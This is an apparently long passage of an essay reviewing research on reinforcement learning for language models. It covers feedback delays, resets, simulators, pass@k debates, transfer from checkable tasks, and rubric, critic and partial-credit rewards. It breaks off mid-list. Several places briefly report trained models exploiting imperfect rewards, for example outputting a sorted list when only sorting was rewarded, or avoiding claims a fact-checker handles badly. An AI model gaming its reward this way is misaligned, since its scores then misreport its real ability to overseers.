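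Trial-and-error training has since worked very well on the same benchmark. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 150 updates, with 1,024 attempts per update, and checked the kernels on 128 GPUs. On 250 KernelBench tasks, the share of correct kernels rose from 74% to 98.8%. The share that beat PyTorch's automatic optimiser rose from 27% to 96.8%, compared with 66% for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading general model at the time. If each attempt had needed one ten-minute check, the checks would have taken almost three years on one GPU but just over eight days on 128.

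Other projects provide similar evidence. *Kevin* (2025), which Rozanov and colleagues cite as a source for their refinement baseline, also trained a model by RL on 180 KernelBench tasks. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) reports an RL-trained model that is competitive with leading general models when measured against the same automatic optimiser.

However, besides data, Dai and colleagues gave the model written instructions on how experts optimise a kernel, and they rewarded it for reaching set milestones instead of for raw speed. With raw speed as the reward, only 60% of kernels beat the optimiser. Their results therefore support the advice to use human expertise, but they count against the idea that a delay of minutes already limits training. Neither experiment provides much evidence about a delay of weeks. We can only calculate that 150 rounds would take almost three years at one week per round.

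### Why attempts must be repeatable

All these calculations assume that a developer can start the same task many times. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this "grindability" matters as much as being able to verify the result. To train a model to program, a developer can take a software project with a missing feature and give each of a thousand agents an identical copy. An online purchase is just as easy to verify, but a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel suggests that this is one reason AI systems have been slower to learn to operate ordinary software than to write it. Developers can build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. This still takes a lot of labour, though he expects AI systems to become good at it soon.

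Identical copies matter because the group-relative update compares each attempt's score with the others in its group. If all attempts start from the same point, a higher score must come from what the model did or from chance. If one agent gets an easy customer and another gets a difficult one, the update will also reward the first agent for having the easier customer.

With a reset, a developer can also return to the middle of a task, change one decision and see what difference it makes. If the environment has no randomness, one rerun with all other decisions held fixed is enough. Without resets, the developer has to compare averages over many separate attempts. By the usual statistical standards, the developer needs about 1,600 attempts with each option to reliably detect that a decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. If each attempt lasts a month, running all these attempts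 one after another would take about 260 years.

Running many attempts in parallel may not help if they affect one another. A thousand agents that buy the same share push up its price, and a thousand start-ups with the same plan compete for the same customers. Beyond a certain point, adding more parallel attempts changes the task the system is supposed to be learning.

Patel's conditions are stricter than necessary, though. OpenAI Five's opponents reacted to its moves and improved during training. This didn't limit its practice, because the opponents were copies of the program and Berner and colleagues could run as many as they wanted. A world that reacts is mainly a problem when the developer can't reproduce its reactions.

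Trial and error can also work without exact repeats. A company whose assistant handles a million similar requests a day can randomly assign two ways of answering and compare the average results. This needs many similar cases, results that arrive fairly soon and people who accept being part of the experiment. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researchers Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's view that such testing limits the speed of AI development. Developers have to wait for a product to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failures, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime.

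### Learning without resets in a changing world

Most RL algorithms assume that the environment returns to a starting state after each attempt. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, note that typical experiments reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, or usually every few seconds or minutes. They built a set of simulated robot tasks with very few resets. Standard algorithms did worse as resets became rarer, and even methods designed for learning without resets often got stuck.

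A reset puts the learner back in the situation it needs to practise. Without one, a robot that has closed a door must open it before it can practise closing it again. If it has pushed an object out of reach, it can't practise with that object at all. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, add that a learner's behaviour determines what evidence it collects. A learner that explores badly may never discover a better way to act. The effects of earlier actions also remain, so it's hard to tell whether a bad result came from the latest decision or a much earlier one.

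The problem gets harder when conditions change over time (a non-stationary environment), because old results stop being a good guide. The useful time B in the formula for M is then no longer than the period for which conditions stay roughly the same. If an attempt takes a month and a market changes substantially every two years, a company that makes one attempt at a time will never have more than about 24 relevant results. When competitors also learn, the company's own success can cause the change, since they may copy or counter whatever worked.

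Neural networks also have trouble learning continually. Training on new experience can destroy older skills (catastrophic forgetting), and long training can gradually reduce a network's ability to learn anything new (loss of plasticity). Developers can prevent forgetting by replaying all past experience or keeping a separate model for every task, but storage or compute then grows without limit.

*Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) describes a method that matched or beat training with resets on two of the four tasks in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark. Learning can therefore succeed without frequent resets, at least in small simulated tasks where the rules stay the same.

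Learning in a world that keeps changing remains an open problem. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they consider desirable in a system that learns continually without resets, including lifelong memory and the ability to credit actions whose effects appear much later. They know of no published evaluation in which a single system showed all ten. But they chose the list themselves, and they accept that a system might learn continually without every property on it. The absence of a system with all ten is also weak evidence of how hard it would be to build one.

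### Simulators and other ways to shorten the wait

A good simulator solves most of these problems because it gives quick results and developers can copy and reset it as often as they like. Berner and colleagues conjectured that their methods would work on any continuous contest between two opposing teams, provided a developer can run hundreds of thousands of simulated copies of it. This condition is hard to meet outside games. Dota 2 is already a computer program, but a simulated factory or customer is only as accurate as its developer's knowledge of the real one.

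Training also makes a simulator's mistakes more harmful, because it favours plans that score well, including those that do so only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution. The plan with the highest simulated score will on average look 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. Real trials can expose the mistake, but then the developer has to wait for their results.

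When developers cannot write a simulator by hand, they can train a network, called a world model, to predict what follows each action. Rozanov and colleagues object that the training data must still come from the real world. If each result takes a week and the world model needs thousands or millions of results, developers face the same delay they were trying to avoid.

This objection is strong for new tasks with few records. It is weaker where many results already exist, because nobody has to wait for them, or where established physics supplies much of the model. Each real result can also improve a very large number of simulated attempts. The important number is therefore how many real results an accurate world model needs, which Rozanov and colleagues don't estimate for any particular task. But past records cover only what people have tried, so a world model trained on them is likely to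 be least reliable about new strategies, which are the main thing trial and error could add.

Developers can also reuse each result, but this may save less data than one would expect. Berner and colleagues found that using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of training, and that using it eight times might prevent the program from ever playing competently. If training requires twice as many updates when each sample is used twice, it needs just as many new samples as before. However, their algorithm was designed for data from the current network, and they suggested that methods more tolerant of old data might do better.

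Stored examples can be more useful than Rozanov and colleagues suggest. They cite an experiment in which a model did very well at competition mathematics after training on 817 carefully chosen examples, 15 times each. They count this as over 12,000 training steps, which they consider too many for a task with slow feedback. But a model can study a stored example 15 times without anyone checking it again. If each example took a week to verify, verifying all 817 would take almost 16 years one at a time, or one week if all the checks could run at once.

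Developers can also predict a slow result instead of waiting for it. In software engineering, running programs in an isolated test environment can be slow enough to limit how much RL a developer can do. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a learned model that scores code without running it, which speeds up training and gives more detailed scores than pass or fail. Such a model is useful only if high scores still correspond to good results after the system being trained has learned to raise its score.

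Finally, a developer can split a long task into parts and check each one early, as Rozanov and colleagues did with their kernels. With the advice, gpt-oss-120b's kernels compiled on 63% of tasks, ran on 56%, were correct on 33% and matched PyTorch's speed on 11%. So 89% of the kernels that compiled also ran, and 59% of those that ran were correct. The early checks work like the clicks of the combination lock. They also save time, because the developer can skip the slower speed test for any kernel that doesn't compile.

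This works when passing an early stage is necessary for success, or at least a good sign of it. For example, a kernel must compile to be useful. But entering a market can be a good decision even if it leads to a loss in the first year, so a developer who rewards first-year profit may train a system to avoid investments that take longer to pay off.

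## Experiments on whether skills trained on checkable tasks carry over

A developer who can't get enough feedback on a task can train a model on other tasks that are quick and easy to check, and hope the skills transfer. What can transfer depends on what the training adds. RL on mathematics might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might only make the model more reliable at using methods it already learned from text. Greater reliability would still be useful, but it wouldn't give the model abilities it hadn't learned from text.

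### Measuring ability with many attempts

Researchers usually try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k measures reliability when k is 1 and comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all when k is in the hundreds.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% and B in 0.01%.

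| Attempts (k) | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 15% | 57% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 51% |

With one attempt, the trained model does almost three times as well as the base model. By 16 attempts the base model is ahead, because training has left the trained model almost unable to solve problem B. If training had instead taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get.

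Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly in mathematics but also in programming and in problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR doesn't take a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can already do.

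Some of their supporting evidence is weak. To show that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, but for only two problems. They also report that a model trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its own base model across the whole range of k. They take this to mean that imitation can add new methods and RL can't. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with RL, and its base model was much larger, so the comparison can't show where the new methods came from.

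Lucky guesses are another problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting a given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the AIME problems that the base model rarely solved. Five of the six clear cases had at least one sound solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if another language model also judges the reasoning correct. Base models often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, and the trained model scored well even when an attempt had to pass every one of several checks. This is a serious objection to the mathematics results, though the judge was a small model that makes mistakes too. The objection is much weaker for programming,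 where lucky guesses almost never pass a full set of tests and the base models still caught up.

### Why the experiments disagree

Other researchers report that RL does add ability. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, using periodic resets and a penalty for drifting too far. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the trained model found solutions that sampling from the base model didn't reach, and it gained most where the base model had struggled. But *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included four of the ProRL researchers, found that more questions lost a verified solution after RL than gained one across the models and benchmarks compared.

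The length of training may explain part of the conflict. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training mostly strengthens answers that are already likely, which can narrow the range of problems a model solves, and that prolonged training can make rarer solutions more likely. Yue and colleagues saw only the narrowing, but left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

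The choice of tasks probably matters more. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that controlled everything the model had learned before RL. RL raised pass@128 only if the earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems were difficult but within reach. This fits the earlier calculation that a model learns nothing from problems it always fails or always solves. It also suggests why mathematics benchmarks are a poor place to look for new abilities, since developers have already trained most base models on a lot of mathematics.

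*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) comes close to a direct comparison. One model first learned the component skills of a task by imitation, and another first learned the complete task. After RL, the first model still outperformed its pre-RL version when each had 512 attempts per problem, which suggests that it was solving problems that sampling alone would have missed. The second model's advantage over its pre-RL version was gone by 32 attempts, so RL had only made solutions it could already produce more likely.

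*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) also reports new combinations, in this case in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training set excluded one pattern of calculation, A/B+C, and all its longer forms, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the pattern. The base model could write such expressions, but it almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on whether the definition includes learning when to use a formula the model could already write.

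So both sides may be right about the tasks they studied. Cheng and colleagues found the same split within one training run, where coverage grew on an unfamiliar planning task and shrank in much of mathematics. RL seems able to combine skills the base model already has in new ways, but there is much less evidence that it can teach skills the model lacks.

### How a right-or-wrong reward reduces variety

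*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) attributes the shrinking coverage to a reward that doesn't favour variety. If the reward is 1 for any right answer and 0 for any wrong one, a model that always gives the same right answer earns as much as one that gives a hundred different right answers.

The penalty for drifting away from the base model changes this, because training then maximises

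accuracy − β × distance from the base model

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Dymetman shows that the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), and then rescales. Take a base model that gives three right answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones with 25% each. If β is 0.455, the factor is 9. The right answers rise to 18%, 39.6% and 32.4%, for a total of 90%, and keep their proportions. As β approaches zero they approach 20%, 44% and 36%, which is the base model with its mistakes removed.

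A real network usually can't represent this ideal exactly. It can easily memorize one right answer, since it only has to make each successive word very likely. It is much harder to keep the original proportions among thousands of right answers while avoiding all the wrong ones. When the penalty is weak, training therefore greatly reduces variety for a small gain in accuracy. Dymetman compares a policy that is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions with one that is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its attempts. The second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064.

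He also trained a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, but the model can see only the previous symbol when it chooses the next. At a moderately weak penalty (β = 0.2), the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it produced 000 alone 97% of the time. With its incorrect sequences removed, the base model would have produced the other six correct ones about half the time.

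This toy model, though, could hardly be both accurate and varied, because it had no memory of the first symbol. One varied policy that Dymetman calculated for comparison was right only about 39% of the time. Large language models can use everything they have written, so accuracy and variety conflict much less in them. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

Loss of variety also doesn't explain the whole result. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's word choices to match its base model, the trained model still solved fewer problems at large k. This may be because adding randomness to the words produces many versions of the same solution. Wu and colleagues found that in some trained models, word choices became more uncertain while final answers became more uniform.

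Developers can change the reward to keep rare solutions. Tu and colleagues describe experiments that gave extra reward for right answers the model was unlikely to produce, which improved theorem proving when the model was allowed many attempts. They also describe training that rewards a model for succeeding at least once in a group of attempts. The narrowing therefore comes at least partly from how developers have usually set up RLVR, and they may be able to avoid much of it.

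### Shortcuts, unequal comparisons and leaked problems

A higher score is also ambiguous when the checker covers only part of the answer. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two puzzles with a single correct solution each. One was to fit as many activities as possible into a timetable without overlaps. The other was to find the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers, where the model could skip numbers but not reorder them. The reward depended only on the count, such as "four activities", but the researchers also tested whether the model had listed the right items.

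On the timetable puzzle, training improved both the counts and the lists. The right list appeared at least once in 256 attempts on 64% of the test problems, up from 14% for the base model. This is a clear exception to Yue and colleagues' pattern. Scoring only the counts would have hidden it, because the base model could reach nearly every correct count within 256 guesses. On the number puzzle, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning. It became better at giving the right length but remained poor at finding the sequence.

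A more detailed check helped on the number puzzle. When the reward required the right sequence, the model's most common answer had the right sequence about 42% of the time, compared with 8% when only the count had to be right. But rewarding an intermediate step in the timetable puzzle reduced accuracy to almost zero. The standard method for that puzzle starts by sorting the activities by finishing time, so Alam and Rastogi tried rewarding correct sorting on its own, and the model then gave the sorted list as its final answer.

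They argue that the gains on the number puzzle came from superficial rules of thumb, partly because a statistical model could predict the trained models' answers from features of the list. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the features included results from patience sorting, a standard way to solve the puzzle correctly. The answers of a model that had mastered the puzzle would therefore have been predictable too. The missing sequences are better evidence for their view.

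Published comparisons can also exaggerate what RL adds. In the example with problems A and B, giving the trained model 16 attempts and the base model one would produce scores of 50% and 15.5%, although the base model does better when both get 16. Tu and colleagues retested seven RL-trained models under uniform conditions. Of 14 published scores, eight were lower on the retest and six were higher, with an average fall of about 2 percentage points. The largest fall was from 46.7% to 30.9%, for a small model on AIME 2024. The ProRL model's six scores were almost unchanged on average, so its published ordinary accuracy seems reliable. Tu and colleagues didn't test whether it could solve problems that its base model can't.

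Differences of a few points on AIME mean little because each year's test has only 30 problems. Tu and colleagues estimate that chance and sampling settings alone can change a score by 3 to 5 points.

They also checked whether models had seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right final answer 58% of the time on MATH-500, a widely used set, when given only the first 80% of each problem. It never did so on AIME 2025, a newer set. Much of the research on RLVR, including most of Yue and colleagues' experiments, starts from Qwen models. Leaked problems can make training look more effective than it is if RL helps a model recall an answer. They can also favour the sceptics, because a base model with hundreds of attempts has many chances to recall a memorised solution. Yue and colleagues' results for a Llama model and for recent programming problems are less open to this objection.

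### Combining skills and extending them to longer tasks

The game-playing agents that Ord cites as precedents hardly transferred their skills between games. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program needed a separately trained network for each game, and so did AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go. But a Go network cannot even represent a different game, because it has inputs for one kind of board and outputs for one set of moves, whereas a language model can at least attempt any task described in words.

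It is less certain whether a model can combine its skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports training models on pairs of mathematical skills and then testing them on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but the models almost always failed to combine them. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a different strategy from the one the models had practised.

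Training models on combined problems helps a great deal. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two checkable problems so that the second depends on the first. Models trained on these pairs were tested on chains of three, which they had not practised. With 4 billion parameters, they reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% for models trained on single problems. With 30 billion, the figures were 78% and 58%. This is good evidence that skills transfer from shorter to longer tasks, at least when the parts are similar.

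Chains that mix different skills are harder, because the model has to turn the result of one step into a suitable input for the next. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on separate skills brought little or no improvement on mixed chains. RL on the chains themselves improved performance on the chains and on the separate skills. A developer who can check only the parts of a long job may therefore fail to train the model to connect them.

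Researchers disagree about whether RL alone can teach a model to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which a model that already had the separate skills learned to combine them through RL. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite for a set of algebra problems. Models that knew the separate skills but had never seen them combined didn't improve at all. A plausible explanation is that they almost never succeeded by chance, so there was almost nothing to reward. Models that had first imitated solutions to two-part problems did improve through RL on problems with three to five parts. A few worked examples may therefore be enough to start the process, which would help with tasks where people can supply some examples but can't judge a million attempts.

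On a long task, a model that has only become more reliable can seem to have gained a new ability. If a single mistake ruins the task, raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% increases the chance of completing 50 steps from about 8% to 61%. But greater reliability doesn't help with steps that the model can't do. *Primitives and Paths* also describes work by Qin and colleagues, who found that RL mainly improved how models carried out solutions they already knew how to plan, and that weak planning limited them on less familiar problems.

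### From mathematics to conversation and back

All of these tests still have answers that a program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer between such tasks and ordinary conversation. Earlier comparisons had usually changed the training questions and the type of reward together, so they couldn't show which mattered. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately, keeping the algorithm and the number of questions the same.

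They started mainly from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and used 5,000 questions in each run. The questions were competition mathematics, questions from many academic fields collected from the web, or requests from everyday chat. The reward came either from checking the response against a known answer or from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences between answers. The reward model was never given the correct answer. Chat requests have no single correct answer, so only the reward model could score those responses.

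The table gives percentages. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge language model picks the tested model's replies over those of a reference system.

| Training questions and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
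| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat transferred well to mathematics and programming. It produced 93% of the gain that mathematics training did on MATH500 and 98% on HumanEval, but only about 60% on the harder AIME problems. Mathematics training also transferred fully to programming, though it included almost no programming questions. These results don't fit Ord's suggestion that RL brings few gains outside the tasks used in training.

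Transfer from mathematics to conversation was only partial. Mathematics training with an answer check produced 71% of the gain from chat training on Arena-Hard and 45% on AlpacaEval 2. Changing only the reward made little difference with mathematics questions, where the final answer is most of what matters, but a large difference with web questions, where the quality of explanations can vary more. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores throughout but still rated the chat-trained model clearly higher. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

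More checkable training may not close this gap. Yin and colleagues' own model, trained on 5,000 web questions with an answer check, scored 35.1% on AlpacaEval 2. They also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which another team had trained from the same base model on 46 times as many such questions, and it scored 30.3%. This result matters for the sceptical argument, which holds only if transfer stays partial as training grows. But it is a single comparison between different training recipes, and both models are small.

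The broad gains may also come more from drawing out existing abilities than from learning new ones. The 8-billion-parameter base model scored only 32.9% on HumanEval, compared with 58.5% for the smaller base model, but reached 85% to 90% in all four of its training runs. A larger model in the same family is unlikely to be so much worse at programming, so it probably failed to answer in the form the test required, and almost any RL corrected this. Chat training on only about 1,000 requests was also enough for most of the gain on MATH500 and all of it on HumanEval.

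Better formatting can't explain all of the improvement. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while badly formatted answers had been rare from the start. All three models they tested on AIME with repeated attempts also beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32. But Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up, so this result doesn't settle whether the training added new abilities.

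The success of chat training is also weak evidence of how well a model can do without expert feedback. Its reward model had already learned from a large collection of human preferences, and Yin and colleagues suggest that it may have picked up signs of correct reasoning from them. People had already put in the work of giving feedback, and the reward model made that feedback easy to reuse.

Transfer to factual questions seems less dependable. Tu and colleagues compared models before and after training in reasoning, on questions that both versions had tried to answer. Accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model and hardly changed for a 32-billion-parameter one, but it rose from 27.5% to 34.6% between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The smaller models had mainly become more willing to answer. Practice at reasoning can't give a model facts it never learned, but it may help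 a larger model recall facts it has learned.

Developers can combine the two kinds of training. Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics first and chat second, and it scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, both higher than with either kind of training alone. But it scored 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2, well below the 61.2% from chat training alone. Partial transfer from the first task matters much less if feedback on the second is available, even from an imperfect judge.

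### Small models and short training runs

Each of Yin and colleagues' runs took about 20 to 27 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, roughly 4,000 to 5,000 times as many, and leading companies have since increased their RL. Alam and Rastogi made only 120 updates to a 7-billion-parameter model, and Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. Results at this scale may not hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

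It is hard to say even which way they would change. A larger base model succeeds at more tasks some of the time, which gives RL more to build on but less to add. Longer training might widen a model's abilities, as the ProRL researchers report, or narrow them further. Companies also train on thousands of different environments at once, whereas these experiments mostly used one or two kinds of question, and the added variety might well encourage more general skills. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, replacing mathematics with questions from many fields raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 5 points under an answer check, but that is still far less variety than the companies use.

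The tasks are also very different from starting a company or running a campaign. A chat reply takes seconds to write and a judge can assess it at once, so the feedback is ambiguous but not slow or rare. To test the sceptical claim directly, researchers would have to give one model increasing amounts of RL on checkable tasks and measure each version on work whose results take months. The test would therefore produce few results, for the same reason that training directly on such work provides little feedback.

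## Experiments with substitute feedback: rubrics, model judges and partial credit

Developers can create feedback for tasks that lack it, so they don't have to rely on transfer from checkable tasks. For example, they can have a language model mark essays in seconds instead of waiting for a teacher. If these marks are good enough, a shortage of expert judgements matters much less. This is the strongest practical reply to the sceptical argument.

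### Marking answers against a rubric

A rubric reward is a training reward from a model that scores an answer against a written list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2026) describes a version in which a judge model reads the question, the answer and the rubric and returns a score between 0 and 1. The judge is often larger and stronger than the model being trained.

Researchers at the investment company Vanguard used a rubric to train a model that turns questions into search queries (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). Experts graded about 100 queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, and a judge model now gives each query a mark of 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. Suppose a user asks when the Hubble went up, and the model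 writes the query "Hubble telescope". With weights chosen for illustration, the score is:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark (out of 2) | Weight × mark / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps what the user wants to know | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Keeps names, numbers and dates | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Makes the search specific | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Is well formed | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.6 |

The query "Hubble Space Telescope launch date" would score 1.0. If the other three queries in its group scored 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the group-relative update would give the best query a weight of +1.41 and the worst −1.41. With a pass/fail reward, the model would learn nothing from this group if none of the four searches found the answer.

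Bansal and colleagues combined the rubric score with a program's score for the documents found. The combined reward distinguished among the eight queries in 44% of groups, versus 6.5% with a pass/fail reward. All eight queries failed under pass/fail in only 18% of groups, so at least half of the extra signal apparently came from ranking queries that already worked. Compared with training on sparse rewards, training on the combined reward increased how often the top three documents contained the answer by up to 6%. Because both the reward and the test questions had known answers, the experiment is stronger evidence for finer scores than for using rubrics when answers are missing.

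Short stories are a better test, because they have no right answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write them. The judge, a frozen copy of the same model, compares stories in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, giving half the total weight to the newest.

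Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. They didn't assess *Rubrics as Rewards*, so only the model judges' results can be used to compare the two methods. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the new method's stories over the starting model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for *Rubrics as Rewards*. On another, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the new method's stories over the starting model's 59% of the time but gave them a slightly lower rubric score, 40.0 against 40.8.

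Motwani and colleagues also improved the model's score on HealthBench, a test of health advice, by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for *Rubrics as Rewards* and 13.5% for rubrics written separately for each question. However, Motwani and colleagues drew their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own marking rubrics, so they had in effect trained the model on the criteria used to mark it.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got weaker results from a rubric judge in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on everyday requests, using GPT-4o-mini as a checklist judge in the manner of Gunjal and colleagues. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 37.2. Training by imitation instead gave 36.3 with 10,000 good answers and 38.5 with 100,000.

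Their own method scored 39.8 and needs no judge model during training. Programs check whether an answer contains key words from good reference answers in the right order, and whether its length and format are suitable. Simple rules tied to good examples can therefore work better than scores from a model judge. But these rules reward similarity to the examples, so a better answer with a different approach may score badly.

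### Training a critic to find the likeliest mistake

Checking every claim in a long answer takes a lot of work, and nobody can list every input on which a program might fail. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the critic, to choose what to check.

Suppose the main model writes in a biography that Marie Curie was born in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and died in 1936. The critic picks the claim it rates most likely to be wrong. If it picks the year of death, a check against Wikipedia finds the error (she died in 1934), so the biography fails and the critic succeeds. If it picks the Nobel Prizes, the biography passes and the critic fails. Training makes both models more likely to repeat what succeeded and less likely to repeat what failed. As the main model improves, the critic has to find less obvious mistakes.

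Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. The share of correct claims in its eight-sentence biographies rose from 65% to 89%. A method that checks every claim reached 87% and needed 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for theirs. Most of the improvement came from leaving out errors, as the average number of false claims fell from 12.0 to 3.0 while the number of true ones rose from 22.5 to 24.3. The same automatic fact-checker provided the training signal and the final scores, so the model may also have learned to avoid claims that this checker handles badly.

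In programming, the critic proposes an input on which the code may fail. The average score on standard benchmarks, which run the code, rose from 55.1 to 56.6. Training with a fixed set of tests reached 55.9 but used eleven times as many problems.

The critic reduces the work of checking, but training still needs a reliable way to check. When Wu and colleagues replaced the fact-checker's verdicts with random ones, training slightly lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, from 61.9% to 60.7%. A critic could point out the weakest assumption in a business plan, but somebody would still have to find out whether it was true.

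### Partial credit for each requirement met

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used partial credit to train a 122-billion-parameter model to work at a computer's command line. A typical task is to search hundreds of changes to a program for the one that caused a fault, repair it and prove that the repair works. A single batch of attempts took hundreds of machine-hours. Each task comes with several automatic checks, and the reward is

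reward = checks passed / 20

Yang and colleagues score a solution by the number of checks it passes, not the share, because they designed each check to represent a roughly similar amount of work. A model that passes 10 of 20 checks on a hard task gets 0.5, and one that passes 2 of 4 on an easy task gets 0.1. A perfect solution to a task with four checks, the median number, therefore scores lower than a solution that passes half the checks on a task with twenty.

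The score still arrives only at the end of the attempt. A second network learns to predict the final score from the work so far. Training uses changes in this prediction to estimate which steps helped.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that programs check, the model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.0% during training with partial credit, a gain of about 13 tasks. An earlier run with a pass/fail reward reached 47.2%. But that run began with a weaker version of the model, which scored 43.8%, used different tasks and started with an untrained prediction network, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from partial credit. The 64.0% is also the highest of several scores the researchers measured on the test during training, and for much of the run the model scored 55% to 57%.

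The share of medium tasks solved rose from 58% to 78%, while the share of the hardest ones rose only from 30% to 33%. On a separate benchmark of 100 hard tasks, the share solved rose from 28.3% to 38.0%. Partial credit may therefore help a model finish tasks it can almost solve but do little for the hardest ones.

A checklist for a new business would be a less reliable guide, because a system could complete items such as hiring staff and signing leases without finding any customers.

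### Learning from written feedback

Written feedback can say what went wrong. If a program crashes, for example, its error log may name the faulty line. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, use such feedback in four steps:

1. The model writes an answer.
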